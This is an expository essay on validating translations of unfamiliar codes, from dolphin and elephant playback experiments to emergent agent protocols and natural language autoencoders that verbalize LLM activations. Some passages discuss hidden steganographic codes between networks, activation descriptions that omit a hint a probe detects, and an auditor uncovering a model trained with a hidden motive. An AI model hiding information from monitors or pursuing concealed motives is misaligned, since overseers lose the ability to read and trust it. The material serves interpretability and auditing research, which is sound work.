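The group had not produced the whistle in the minute before any of the eight successful trials. The researchers couldn't see which dolphin replied, so a companion might have copied the whistle instead of its owner answering. They consider this unlikely because the replies came at 1.83 per minute, while dolphins normally produce about 0.2 copies per minute of a whistle they have just heard. Two trials used natural recordings instead of synthetic copies and accounted for 12 of the 22 replies. The effect doesn't depend on those two trials, since 6 of the 10 synthetic copies also drew a reply, but the sample is small. The Wilson interval for 8 out of 12 runs from 39 to 86 percent.

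The controls are even more closely matched in *African elephants address one another with individually specific name-like calls* (Pardo, Fristrup and colleagues, 2024). A program correctly identified a call's intended receiver from its sound in 27.5 percent of 437 cases, compared with 8.0 percent when the researchers scrambled the acoustic measurements. They then played calls to 17 elephants in Kenya. Fifteen of them heard, at least a week apart, two calls from the same caller, one originally addressed to them and one to another elephant, so the caller's voice couldn't explain a difference in response. After hearing calls addressed to them, elephants approached the loudspeaker sooner, called sooner and called about 2.4 times as often.

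Specialists disagree about this result. Karl Berg, a biologist quoted by The Public's Radio, found the playbacks very convincing. Kurt Hammerschmidt, who studies vocal communication at the German Centre for Primate Studies, saw no evidence of names and pointed out that only 3 of the 17 elephants had called more. The zoologist Yossi Yovel told National Geographic that fewer than 500 calls was very little data, and that a name should be one that several callers use. Pardo and colleagues' results support his second point. When their program hadn't been trained on a caller's calls to a particular receiver, it identified that receiver correctly 1.1 percent of the time, no better than chance. The playbacks are moderate evidence that a call contains something its intended receiver recognizes, but much weaker evidence that it contains a name.

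A signal may have no visible immediate effect but change how the receiver responds to a later event. Dominant female baboons sometimes grunt to a subordinate they have just attacked, and the subordinate may do nothing visible. Cheney and Seyfarth describe an experiment with 15 pairs of females in which researchers waited after a fight and then played the dominant female's scream, which the subordinate might take as a threat. Subordinates looked towards the loudspeaker for less time if the dominant female had grunted to them after the fight. An approach without a grunt didn't have this calming effect. The researchers couldn't control which females grunted, so the grunters may have differed in other ways, but the design shows how to detect a delayed effect.

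A response establishes much less without a comparison. In 2021 Brenda McCowan and colleagues broadcast a recorded contact call to a humpback whale known as Twain in south-east Alaska. She answered for about 20 minutes, and early in the exchange she tended to match the intervals between broadcasts. Their 2023 account describes this as an interaction, which seems fair. But they tested one whale with one call, so nobody knows whether she would have answered a different call in the same way. Her behaviour would fit a call that meant "hello", "who are you?" or "come here".

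Playback can disturb wild animals, which is partly why Paradise, Gruber and Kalai (2025) argue in *On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators* that observation may suffice while translators are still crude. With agents, the investigator can work on a saved copy and discard it afterwards.

### The Coller Dolittle criteria

A prize for research on communication with animals now makes a response one of its formal requirements. The Jeremy Coller Foundation's *Introducing the Coller Dolittle Challenge* sets out three criteria for the annual award of $100,000:

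- The method must be non-invasive.
- The research must demonstrate communication in more than one context, such as alarm and foraging, using the animal's own signals.
- The animal must respond measurably to signals broadcast to it.

The Jeremy Coller Foundation's *Scientists win US$100,000 in 2026 Coller Dolittle prize for latest step forward* (2026) announced that Julie Elie of the University of California, Berkeley, had won the prize for her work on zebra finches. Elie sorted the finches' calls into 11 types, with meanings such as hunger or aggression. She then trained birds to press a button that played calls, rewarding only one type with seeds each day. The birds learned to wait for the end of a rewarded call and to interrupt the others.

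The birds' mistakes are the best evidence that her categories matter to them. They confused long-distance and short-distance contact calls, which sound very different but have related uses, but never confused short contact calls with short alarm calls, which sound similar. If the birds were sorting by sound alone, they should have confused the similar-sounding calls instead.

The criteria require less than this. Nobody has to predict the animal's response from the translation, so an animal could respond measurably in two contexts to signals that the researchers had translated wrongly. There is also a grand prize, either $500,000 in cash or a $10 million investment, for communication in which the animal doesn't recognize that it is dealing with humans. Even winning it would mainly show that the signals were convincing.

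### Edit the messages between agents

The investigator saves the agents' game just before the message arrives, writes down what each candidate translation predicts the receiver will do, and reruns the game with a different message and everything else unchanged. Some reruns should keep the original message, because a receiver that chooses partly at random will sometimes change its action even when the message stays the same. If the receiver always takes its most probable action, a hundred reruns of one game with the same message will give the same result and count as only one observation, so the investigator needs many different games.

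A small edit is to replace a message with another that has the same translation. In Kottur and colleagues' codebook, both "14, 31" and "40, 1" stood for a filled red triangle. If the receiver guessed different attributes after each, the English would be leaving out something the receiver uses. Matching guesses are weaker evidence that the translation is complete, because the task may not require the missing part. K and M also lead to identical behaviour if the receiver only has to choose between two red objects.

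The next edit changes one claim and leaves the others alone. To test the colour claim in "probably red", the investigator replaces K with M, and the receiver should switch from the red object to the blue one. No message in this protocol differs from K only in shape. The investigator can test a claim about shape by changing the choices instead:

| Choice offered with K | Expected pick if K means "probably red" | Expected pick if K means "a red circle" | What the receiver does |
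| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red circle or blue circle | Red circle | Red circle | Picks the red circle |
| Red circle or red square | Either | Red circle | Picks each about half the time |
| Red square or blue circle | Red square | Either | Picks the red square |

Only the second and third choices can distinguish between the two translations. If the receiver guesses at random between the red circle and the red square, it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of picking the circle in all ten independent games.

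These choices don't separate "probably red" from "red", because the receiver picks red on K in both cases. Changing the stakes can separate them. Suppose a correct choice of red earns 1 point and a correct choice of blue earns 12. A receiver that gives red a probability of 0.9 should now pick blue, for an expected 1.2 points instead of 0.9. A receiver that gives red a probability of 0.95 should still pick red, for an expected 0.95 points instead of 0.6. This test works only if the receiver takes stakes into account. A language model might, but a small network trained on one reward would not.

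The most demanding edit is to write a new message from English. Suppose a translator has learned from the messages 1256, 1278 and 3456 that 12 and 34 mean "red" and "blue", while 56 and 78 mean "circle" and "square". The translator should write "a blue square" as 3478. If the receiver picks the blue square from all four objects, the translator has correctly combined its units in a message it never saw. The receiver's choice is more informative than a total reward, such as the one from Andreas and colleagues' driving game, because the investigator can tell which claim the receiver acted on.

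For each edit, the investigator compares the receiver's action with the written prediction and with a baseline, such as the best guess from the choices alone. In longer tasks, a message may affect the receiver only later, as the baboon's grunt does. Lowe and colleagues' basic measure would miss this because it covers only the receiver's next action. To catch such effects, the investigator can add or delete a message, let the game run on, and present the same later event in both versions.

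### When the edited message is too strange

A network produces an output for any input, including messages that no sender would send. If the investigator changes "14, 31" to "14, 1", the new message may not be in the codebook. The receiver will still output some colour or shape, and the investigator could easily mistake that output for the meaning of the changed symbol.

When messages are vectors, it is harder to notice that an edited message is unlike any the receiver has received before. Suppose K is the number 1 and M is −1. The midpoint, 0, is well within the range of real messages, but the receiver has never received it, and its response need not mean "undecided". In a message of a thousand numbers, every number can look normal while the combination is unlike anything in the log. Borrowing whole messages from other games is safer. If the test needs an artificial vector, the investigator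 should compare it with the nearest real messages and check whether small changes to it alter the receiver's action.

A common message can also be unusual in its context. For example, K is common, but if the receiver has never been sent K when all the available objects are blue, its choice in that case is poor evidence of what K means. If an edited message contradicts the earlier conversation, a language model may ignore it or respond with a request for clarification. The investigator might then wrongly conclude that the message had no effect, or that it was a question.

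As a control, the investigator can rebuild known messages without changing their content, using the same tool that writes the edited ones. King and Janik used synthetic whistles in a similar way, and the dolphins' replies showed that a copy could work without the owner's voice. If the receiver acts on the rebuilt messages as it does on the originals, a failed prediction after an edit is evidence against the translation. If it doesn't, the tool may be at fault, and the investigator should repair it before judging the translation.

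## Translate back, and know what a good match leaves open

In a round-trip check, an investigator translates a message into English, translates the English back into the protocol, and compares the result with the original. The check requires no log of situations and no human judge, so the investigator can run it on every message in an archive.

A good match shows that the English carries information about the original. If a translator wrote "an object" for both K and M, the back-translator could only guess which message the English came from, and would be wrong half the time. If every K comes back as K and every M as M, the two English texts must differ in a way the back-translator can detect.

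A poor match is harder to interpret, because an accurate translation can fail the test. When two messages mean the same thing, as in Kottur and colleagues' codebook, the back-translator can't tell from a correct translation which one the agent sent. A fairer test is whether the receiver makes the same guess after the back-translated message as after the original.

### Perfect scores from misleading English

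Suppose a translator writes "blue" for K and "red" for M, and the back-translator turns "blue" into K and "red" into M. Every message comes back unchanged. But a person who reads "blue" for K and must choose between a red object and a blue one will be right one time in ten. By the belief criterion, "blue" is about 2.38 nats from K, twice as far as "circle". Training two translators together to restore the original message, as in Levy and colleagues' back-translation, rewards them equally with or without the swap.

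Back-translation can also succeed when the English is uninformative. If the translator writes "an object" for K and "some object" for M, a back-translator can learn to tell the two apart perfectly, but a human reader learns nothing about the target.

Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, found something very similar in a system that translates images. They trained CycleGAN's two neural networks on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network turned photographs into maps, and the other did the reverse. Training rewarded them for producing realistic images and for restoring the original after a round trip. In one test, a photograph showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The map showed the roof as plain grey, but the dots returned in the photograph reconstructed from it.

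A map can't show everything in a photograph, since many photographs with different roofs and trees fit the same map. The first network had stored the missing details in tiny variations in the map's pixels, and the second had learned to read them. When Chu and colleagues added noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256, too little for a person to notice, the reconstruction changed almost as much as with any stronger noise. Saving the map as a compressed JPEG file destroyed the reconstruction.

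English can carry hidden information in similar ways, through word order, the choice between synonyms, or invented details. An investigator can check for a hidden code by having someone who hasn't seen the message reword the English before it goes to the back-translator. If the code is the choice between "an object" and "some object", rewording both as "a thing" makes the score fall to chance. Rewording doesn't expose the swap of red and blue, because the back-translator still turns "blue-coloured" into K. To catch the swap, the investigator needs a back-translator built separately, from logged situations. It would have learned that the sender uses M for blue objects, so it would turn "blue" into M and the round trip would fail.

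### Natural language autoencoders

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, built at the AI company Anthropic, that translates a language model's activations into English and back. An activation is a list of numbers that the model computes partway through processing a text. The model uses it in its own later steps, so it isn't a message between agents, but the test has the same form because activations are also an unknown code.

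The system has two modules, both made from copies of the language model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation h and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens (words or word fragments). The reconstructor receives only z and produces an activation R(z). Training minimizes the average squared distance between the two:

L = E[ ‖h − R(z)‖² ]

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with the original activation as the right answer. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a closer reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

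FVE = 1 − L / E[ ‖h − h̄‖² ]

Here h̄ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gave an error of 0.80 and the reconstructor's error was 0.24, the FVE would be 1 − 0.24/0.80 = 0.7.

This objective doesn't require readable English, and in some early runs the descriptions became garbled even as the FVE rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore start by training both modules on summaries written by Anthropic's model Claude. This training alone gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Further training, with a penalty for drifting from the starting style, raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

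They offer several kinds of evidence that the descriptions also become more informative:

- They trained the system on three Claude models and ran five tests in which they could anticipate what an activation should contain. Scores rose during training, though sometimes only slightly. In one test, the gain was from 83 to 86 percent.
- Rewording the descriptions, reordering their points or translating them into French reduced the FVE only a little, so the modules were probably not relying on a hidden code like CycleGAN's.
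- They edited a description and observed the effect on the model. Claude was about to complete a couplet with "rabbit", and the description of its activation mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference to the model's activation. About half the time, the model switched to a rhyme such as "mouse" or "house".

The edited description is the strongest evidence of the three, because it connects the English to what the model did next. It is like editing a message between agents and watching how the receiver responds.

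The main limitation Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge is that the verbalizer's descriptions can include false details. For a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a particular chronicle that the text didn't mention. Claims about a text's general theme were more often right than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring words were more reliable than isolated ones. The researchers also warn that the verbalizer might add inferences that the activation doesn't contain. Generating a long description for every activation takes a lot of computation, so they can't run the system on every word of a long transcript.

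In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) examined four systems Anthropic released for open models. The text the model had read contradicted or did not support 76 to 93 percent of the claims in the systems' descriptions. The descriptions were still highly informative, since a judge who saw only a description could pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96 percent of the time.

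Researchers disagree about whether training makes the false details worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false details stayed roughly constant during training in Claude. Lek and colleagues retrained the system on three smaller models and found that false claims and bad writing increased as the FVE rose. In one case, the source gave a musician's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the description gave several incompatible names, including Kristopher Ellis. A false name can still help the reconstructor if the verbalizer uses it consistently for texts of that kind.

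Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation while describing it wrongly. In the running example, a translator that always writes "a red circle" for K and "a blue square" for M passes the round trip perfectly, even though it invents a shape every time.

### Why the score can't show what the words mean

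Denamganaï proves that this problem affects every score of this kind. Let V be the verbalizer and R the reconstructor. Let σ be any rule that replaces each possible text with another and can be undone, such as exchanging "red" and "blue" throughout. Build a new verbalizer that writes σ(V(h)) instead of V(h), and a new reconstructor that first undoes σ and then works as before. The round trip gives

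R( σ⁻¹( σ( V(h) ) ) ) = R( V(h) )

Every activation comes back exactly as it did with the original pair, so any score based only on the returned activations is the same.

A human reader doesn't undo σ. According to Denamganaï's companion result, a judge who reads the altered descriptions does exactly as well as one who reads the originals but misunderstands every word according to σ. The judge's success therefore depends on whether the verbalizer uses words the same way the judge does, which the reconstruction score doesn't measure. Useful and useless descriptions can have the same score, so no pass mark, however high, guarantees that a reader will understand the descriptions correctly.

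The proof shows only what is possible. Both modules start as models that already know English, so training is unlikely to produce a clean swap of "red" and "blue". Denamganaï notes that high scores and readable descriptions might still be correlated among the systems that training actually produces.

An experiment by Michael Zhang and Alex Turner (2026), which Denamganaï cites, suggests that they need not. Zhang and Turner trained the system on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and changed only the initial descriptions, which were normal in one version and deliberately implausible in the other. A language model then judged how many of the resulting claims were plausible.

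| | Normal start | Implausible start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Variance explained after training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims before reconstruction training | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two versions reconstruct activations about equally well, but the second makes about a tenth as many plausible claims as the normal one. Reconstruction training improved the second version's claims only slightly and made the normal version's claims worse. The exact percentages depend on how strict the judge was, and nobody seems to have checked that against human opinion, but the same judge rated both versions.

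A different audit, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), tests whether each claim in a description is true of the activation. It reverses one claim at a time and checks whether the reconstruction gets worse. Denamganaï reports that only about 2 percent of the prominent claims passed at the audit's chosen threshold. Reversing any one of the others did not lower the score much.

### Picking the true account from close false ones

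Denamganaï tests whether a judge can pick the true account of a conversation from close false ones. A language model reads a conversation and writes a short true account of one aspect of it, such as its topic or what the user asked for. The model then writes up to eight false accounts by changing one or two claims. If the true account mentions a "reality-shifting adventure", for example, a false one might mention a "time-traveling adventure". Filters discard a false account if its new words appear in the conversation, or if a judge who has read the conversation doesn't reject it. The judge under test then sees the true and false accounts, along with a description of one activation from the end of the conversation.

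The score is the share of false accounts that the judge ranks below the true one, with ties counted as half, so random choices score 0.5. But a judge can beat 0.5 without any evidence if the false accounts sound edited. Denamganaï therefore repeats the test with the same line-up and a description from a different conversation. The score from this repeat is the shuffled-evidence floor, and the gain is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score that the right description closes:

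gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)

With a score of 0.615 and a floor of 0.563, the gain is 0.052/0.437, or about 12 percent.

The same method works for agents. In the running example, the log provides the true account, such as "the target was a red circle". A colour line-up pairs it with "the target was a blue circle", and a shape line-up pairs it with "the target was a red square". An English translation from another game would lead to the correct choice half the time, so the floor is 0.5.

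| English for K and M | Round-trip accuracy | Score and gain, colour line-up | Score and gain, shape line-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "probably red", "probably blue" | 100% | 0.9, gain 80% | 0.5, gain 0 |
| "blue", "red" | 100% | 0.1, gain −80% | 0.5, gain 0 |
| "an object", "some object" | 100% | 0.5, gain 0 | 0.5, gain 0 |
| "a red circle", "a blue square" | 100% | 0.9, gain 80% | 0.5, gain 0 |

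All four translators pass the round trip, but two of them fail the colour line-up. The shape line-up gives no credit for invented shapes. However, unless the judge may answer "can't tell", as in the anchor test, its score doesn't distinguish a translator that invents shapes from one that leaves shape out.

Denamganaï ran the line-ups on two open models. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B, based on 96 conversations. He used both a language model and reconstructors as judges. For the reconstructors, he converted the description and each account into activations and chose the account closest to the description. The last column comes from an easier test, in which the false accounts were true accounts of other conversations.

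| Judge and evidence | Score | Floor | Gain in rejecting false details | Gain in recognizing the conversation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language model, full conversation | 0.999 | 0.603 | 99.7% | 94.7% |
| Language model, description | 0.615 | 0.563 | 12.0% | 73.3% |
| Qwen's own reconstructor, description | 0.526 | 0.424 | 17.8% | 58.4% |
| Another model's reconstructor, description | 0.445 | 0.323 | 18.1% | 63.6% |

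The judge could use the descriptions to recognize which conversation they came from, but they did little to help it reject a false detail about that conversation. The second model, Gemma-3-12B, had similar results, with gains of 77 percent for recognizing the conversation and 26 percent for rejecting false details. Denamganaï attributes the difference to training, which compares each reconstruction with a single target and doesn't test whether a description rules anything out. A rough summary is enough to distinguish a conversation about trademarks from one about bread, but not from one about copyright.

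The reconstructors' small gains came mostly from matching wording. When Denamganaï replaced the true account with a paraphrase, their gains fell to between 2 and 7 percent, too small to distinguish from zero, while the language model's stayed at about 12 percent. The floor matters because a reconstructor can score well even with the wrong descriptions. The other model's reconstructor scored 0.721 on the paraphrase and 0.699 on descriptions of the wrong conversations.

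Both systems were bad at rejecting false details, and a private code between the two modules doesn't explain these poor results. A reconstructor that had never trained with Qwen's verbalizer did as well with its descriptions as Qwen's own reconstructor. Gemma's own reconstructor did have an advantage of about 12 percentage points with Gemma's descriptions before paraphrasing, so that pair probably shared some conventions that another reconstructor would miss.

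The gains are approximate because a description of the wrong conversation may mislead a judge, which would lower the floor and make the right description look more helpful than it is. A single activation also may not hold every fact in a conversation, and a faithful description can't include facts the activation lacks. A simple decoder applied directly to Qwen's activations gained only 17 percent, so the verbalizer may not have caused all of the loss of detail.

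### The hint experiment

Denamganaï's second experiment largely avoids that uncertainty by testing a fact that he could show was in the activation. The models answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter, once without a hint and once with each of four hints. One hint cited a Stanford professor's opinion, and another showed what looked like a hidden grading function. If the model answered B without the hint and switched to D when the hint pointed to D, the hint had caused the answer. For comparison, Denamganaï pointed the same hint to B, the answer the model would have given anyway. Both transcripts show a hint followed by the letter it pointed to, so only the run without a hint reveals whether the hint caused the answer.

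The judge had to decide whether the hint drove the answer or the model would have given it anyway. Hints that changed an answer always pointed to a wrong option, while the others often pointed to the right one. A judge who knew the subject could therefore score 0.82 on one set of questions without learning anything about the model, so Denamganaï also scored the judges on cases where every hint pointed to a wrong option.

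None of the 465 descriptions of Qwen's activations just before the answer mentioned a hint, and judges who relied on them gained at most about 8 percent. But a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, could distinguish hint-driven answers from independent ones. On two sets of questions, it ranked a hint-driven answer above an independent one 73 and 72 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. For Gemma, the figures were 87 and 76 percent, and again no description mentioned the hint.

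The descriptions had therefore left out something in the activation that an auditor would want to know. The result covers one narrow task and one position in the text. Descriptions taken at the end of the hint did repeat the hint's content, but they did so whether or not the hint changed the answer.

### Sources of hypotheses, and proposed repairs

Descriptions with this pattern of errors can still suggest what to investigate. An early version of Claude sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned the foreign language long before the model switched to it, which led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect that some training examples had translated questions but untranslated answers. They searched the training data and found such examples.

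Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports a more systematic trial. An automated auditor had to discover the hidden motive of a model that researchers had trained to misbehave. Without access to the training data, it succeeded in 12 to 15 percent of attempts with the descriptions and in less than 3 percent with other tools, so most attempts failed even with the descriptions. Anthropic recommends reading the descriptions for themes rather than single claims, and confirming findings by independent methods. An investigator can likewise use English translations of agent messages to choose which messages to edit and which situations to test.

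Lek and colleagues also propose a change to the training, to fix a flaw in the reward. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. A description that narrows it down to east or west rules out half the possibilities, but it receives no reward because east and west cancel out, leaving the reconstructor's best single guess no better than before. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a blurred copy of the activation. If that copy lies between north and east, the description rules out north, the estimate moves towards east, and the verbalizer is rewarded. On three models, Flow-NLA kept most of the gains in usefulness and slowed the growth of false claims. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that it still rewards predicting the activation rather than describing the text truthfully, so unsupported claims can still increase the reward.

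*Train the Model, Not the Reader* proposes training the monitored model instead, so that its activations are easier to decode. Denamganaï suggests adding the line-up to the verbalizer's training and rewarding descriptions that help a judge prefer true accounts to close false ones. He hasn't yet tested this. His proposal addresses the problem most directly, because it rewards the ability that readers need, but it requires accounts already known to be true. For an agent protocol, the investigator can take these from the log of what the sender saw, but needs to keep some out of training for the final test.

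## Rule out a translator that invents fluent text

A language model trained on a lot of English can write sensible sentences in response to any input, including one it can't interpret. For example, Paradise and colleagues asked several language models to translate a Wikipedia article from Santali, an Indian language with little text online. The article describes a disused railway line in the city of Patna. GPT-3.5 returned an essay about forest people and wild animals. GPT-4 wrote about the Sarna religion and included census figures. GPT-5 wrote about the railway. A reader who didn't know Santali would have had no reason to prefer GPT-5's translation to the others.

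Grading the English on its own doesn't help detect invented text. When a language model graded whole-article translations without seeing a correct version, it gave at least 90 out of 100 to more than 94 percent of GPT-5's translations and more than 94 percent of those by the smaller GPT-4o-mini, and the smaller model did better. When a grader compared these high-scoring translations with the real English articles, many of the translations by GPT-4o-mini scored 0.

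We can see how this happens by looking at an ideal translator, which would weigh each English sentence t by

p(t | m, c) ∝ p(t | c) · p(m | t, c)

Here m is the message, c is the context (anything else the translator can see), and ∝ means "is proportional to". The factor p(t | c) is how likely the sentence t is in that context before anyone reads the message. The factor p(m | t, c) is how likely the sender would be to use this message if it meant t. A translator that can't read the protocol has no basis for estimating p(m | t, c), so that factor is about the same for every sentence, and the translator writes whatever people usually say in such a context. Real translators can fail in the same way, even though they don't carry out this calculation.

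### Four controls

To find out how much of the English comes from the message, the investigator removes or replaces the message and scores the translation again.

| Control | What the translator gets | What a high score would mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained agents | Messages from agents that never learned the game | The score doesn't depend on a learned code |
| Wrong situation | This game's context with a real message from another game | The English would suit almost any game |
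| Blank message | This game's context with an empty message | The translator's default sentence is enough |
| Context only | This game's context, with a translator trained without messages | The context gives the answer away |

Levy and colleagues showed with picture games that untrained agents are the easiest control to beat, because the translator may turn their messages into gibberish. The messages may also carry some information, because an untrained network can still respond differently to different pictures.

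The translator should still produce normal English when given a message from another game, since it has been trained on similar messages. Denamganaï used such messages to obtain the floor for his line-ups. A blank message shows most directly what the translator writes by default, but a translator that has never received one may produce strange output, so the investigator should include some blank messages in its training.

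The translator trained on context alone is usually the strongest baseline. Suppose the translator in the running example can also see the scene around the target, and the scene is enough to guess the target's colour correctly in 80 percent of games. A translator that ignores the messages will then be right 80 percent of the time, and one that follows K and M will be right 90 percent of the time. Both do much better than coin-flipping, but the messages add only 10 percentage points.

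The two translators are easier to distinguish in games where the scene and the message indicate different colours. If errors from the scene and the message are unrelated, this happens in 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 26 percent of games. In those games, the message is right about 69 percent of the time (0.18/0.26) and the scene about 31 percent.

### Descriptions that add nothing to the text

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) used the context-only control on verbalizers that answer questions about a target model's activations. If the target's input text mentions the United States and the question is about the country's currency, the verbalizer should answer "dollar".

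They tested two methods that predate natural language autoencoders. Patchscopes inserts one activation into a verbalizer that has had no special training. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) inserts the activations for the whole text into a verbalizer trained to answer questions about them. For the control, the researchers gave a model of the same type the text and the question, but no activations. These are the average shares of correct answers for six kinds of fact:

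| | Llama, 8 billion parameters | Ministral, 8 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

On average, the text-only model did as well as or better than both methods, even though it tends to give long answers and the scoring counted only the first 20 tokens. LIT was more accurate on some kinds of fact. With Llama, LIT named athletes' sports correctly 84 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for the text-only model, but it was worse at naming the country a food comes from (45 percent compared with 58).

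Li and colleagues also trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from Llama's activations, then had an ordinary Llama model answer from the reconstruction. This method also averaged 0.64. A good score on these questions therefore shows that the activations still contain the text, but not that the verbalizer has found anything the target model added.

To test that, the researchers needed facts that only the target had learned. They made up people with favourite foods, sports and so on, trained the target on their biographies, and asked the verbalizer about them. When the facts suited the names, so that guessing from the name would often work, LIT gave the correct country 72 percent of the time. After the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, it was right 3 percent of the time. When both the names and the facts were entirely made up, LIT and Patchscopes scored 0 on all six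 attributes, although a separate check had confirmed that the target had learned the answers.

The reverse experiment, in which the verbalizer learned about the invented people and the target did not, is even more relevant to translation. The target's activations could not have contained the answers, but LIT was still right 27 percent of the time on average and Patchscopes 37 percent. When both models had learned about such people, the averages were 24 and 35 percent. Some of these answers were probably lucky, because each attribute had at most ten possible values and Patchscopes gets one try per layer. But the verbalizer did no better when the target had learned the facts too, so its correct answers are not evidence that it read them from the activations.

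These results show that a test is uninformative if the translator can pass it with its own knowledge. They cover two methods and fairly small models, so they don't prove that every verbalizer invents text. Li and colleagues suggest collecting questions that the target and the verbalizer would answer differently, then checking whether the target's activations change the verbalizer's answer. For an agent protocol, the games in which the scene and the message disagree serve the same purpose.

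### Packard's false decipherments

Scholars of ancient scripts faced a similar problem with Linear A, the undeciphered Cretan script from which Linear B developed. Many of its signs resemble Linear B signs, so scholars often read them with the sound values Ventris assigned to Linear B and look for familiar names. A determined reader may find matches whatever values he uses. Georgopoulos (1996), in *Observations on the Phonetic Structure of the Minoan Linear A Script*, quotes a 1953 warning that the Cretan texts will yield translations in any language one chooses.

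In the 1970s David Packard measured how many matches chance alone would produce, as Steele and Meißner explain in *From Linear B to Linear A*. He made nine false decipherments by randomly redistributing the sound values among signs of similar frequency. Under each set of values, he counted how many Linear A words resembled words on the Linear B tablets from Knossos. Ventris's values produced five times as many matches as the false ones did on average.

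Ventris's values did not produce significantly more matches than the false ones with Linear B names from mainland Greece. This fits the theory, because names from Linear A should have survived mainly in Crete. If the true values had produced as many extra matches on the mainland as in Crete, the method itself would probably have been creating them.

The comparison supports Ventris's values only as a set, since a set with several wrong values could still beat a random one. Georgopoulos complains that Packard is vague about which values his result confirms. The comparison also doesn't show what the words mean. Scholars can pronounce much of Linear A approximately but still can't understand it.

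An investigator can make false translators for agents in the same way, by swapping the English translations of messages that are about equally common. If the real translator writes "a red circle" for 1256 and "a blue square" for 3478, a false one might always write the reverse. Its English is just as fluent and each message still has a fixed translation, so any difference in score must come from which message goes with which English. If the real translator's assignments were no better than random, it would still have a 1 in 10 chance of outscoring nine false ones. With 999 false translators, the chance falls to 1 in 1,000.

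A translator built for one pair of agents should fail on messages from a separately trained pair. If it turns those messages into equally convincing accounts of the game, it is probably making up much of what it writes for the original pair too.

### The shuffle test

All of these controls need a score, and most ways of scoring a translation require a log of situations. Paradise and colleagues propose a test called ShufflEval that needs only the English:

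1. Divide a conversation or text into segments, such as turns, and translate each one without showing the translator the others.
2. Put the translated segments in a random new order.
3. Ask a judge which order makes more sense, the original or the new one. Ask again with the two versions presented the other way round, because some judges favour whichever they see first.
4. Repeat with other random orders and average the answers.

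The loss is the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers the wrong order:

L = (1/2R) · Σ ( aᵣ + bᵣ ), summed from r = 1 to R

R is the number of random orders. aᵣ is 1 if the judge prefers the r-th shuffled version when it comes first, and 0 if the judge prefers the original. bᵣ is defined the same way for the comparison in which the shuffled version comes second. Paradise and colleagues used R = 10, or 20 comparisons per text. L is 0 for a perfect result and about 0.5 if the order of the translations makes no difference.

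Suppose two agents exchange three messages, and the translator turns them into "What colour is it?", "Probably red" and "Then I'll take the red circle". There are five other orders, such as putting the decision before the question. A sensible judge would prefer the original to all five, so L = 0. A translator that writes typical picture captions might produce "Two dogs on a beach", "A man riding a horse" and "A table with a laptop". No order of these makes more sense than another, so L will be close to 0.5.

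The translator must work on one message at a time. If it saw all three messages, it could make up a coherent story about anything and get a perfect score. It also shouldn't know a message's position in the conversation, because a translator that always wrote "Hello" for the opening turn and "Goodbye" for the last would do well without reading anything. Running the test with blank messages will reveal leaks like these, since L should be about 0.5 if there are none.

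A single short dialogue is weak evidence that a translator is faithful. Even if the translations have nothing to do with the messages, the original order has a 1 in 6 chance of making the most sense, which would give the translator a perfect score. Over 100 such dialogues, that translator's average loss would be below 0.44 only about one time in twenty.

### How well the test worked

Paradise and colleagues tried the test on languages for which correct translations exist. They took the first six paragraphs of ten Wikipedia articles in each of ten languages with little online text. Fifteen language models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, translated the paragraphs one at a time. GPT-5 judged the order of the paragraphs, and GPT-4 separately scored each translation from 0 to 100 by comparing it with the English version of the article.

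They also had GPT-5 invent ten languages for alien species, including a species that communicates by rearranging organs that orbit its body. These languages came with English translations, and the segments were sentences instead of paragraphs. Two of the 15 translators couldn't be included because the description of a language was too long for them.

| | Wikipedia articles | Invented languages |
| --- | --- | --- |
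| Judge's accuracy on the correct English | 96% | 94% |
| Correlation with reference scores, across translators | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Correlation with reference scores, across languages | 0.86 | 0.94 |

For the 1,500 individual article-translator pairs, the correlation was only 0.54. The researchers suggest that averaging removes noise, which arises partly because the English articles aren't exact translations. The test is therefore much better at ranking translators over many texts than at showing whether a particular translation is right.

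Even the high correlations somewhat overstate how well the method works. The translators ranged from very weak to very strong, and ranking such a group is easier than choosing between two good translators. GPT-5 also invented the alien languages, wrote their correct translations, took part as a translator and judged the results, so its habits could have raised the agreement. The translators also received detailed descriptions of the invented languages, and nobody has such descriptions for whale communication or a new agent protocol.

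Prior knowledge may also have helped with the real languages. *Translation or Recitation?* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) found that overlap between training and test material and a model's earlier exposure to a language together explain much of the variation in scores for languages with very little data. Paradise and colleagues chose recently created articles, but a translator could have learned about the same subject from an older English article.

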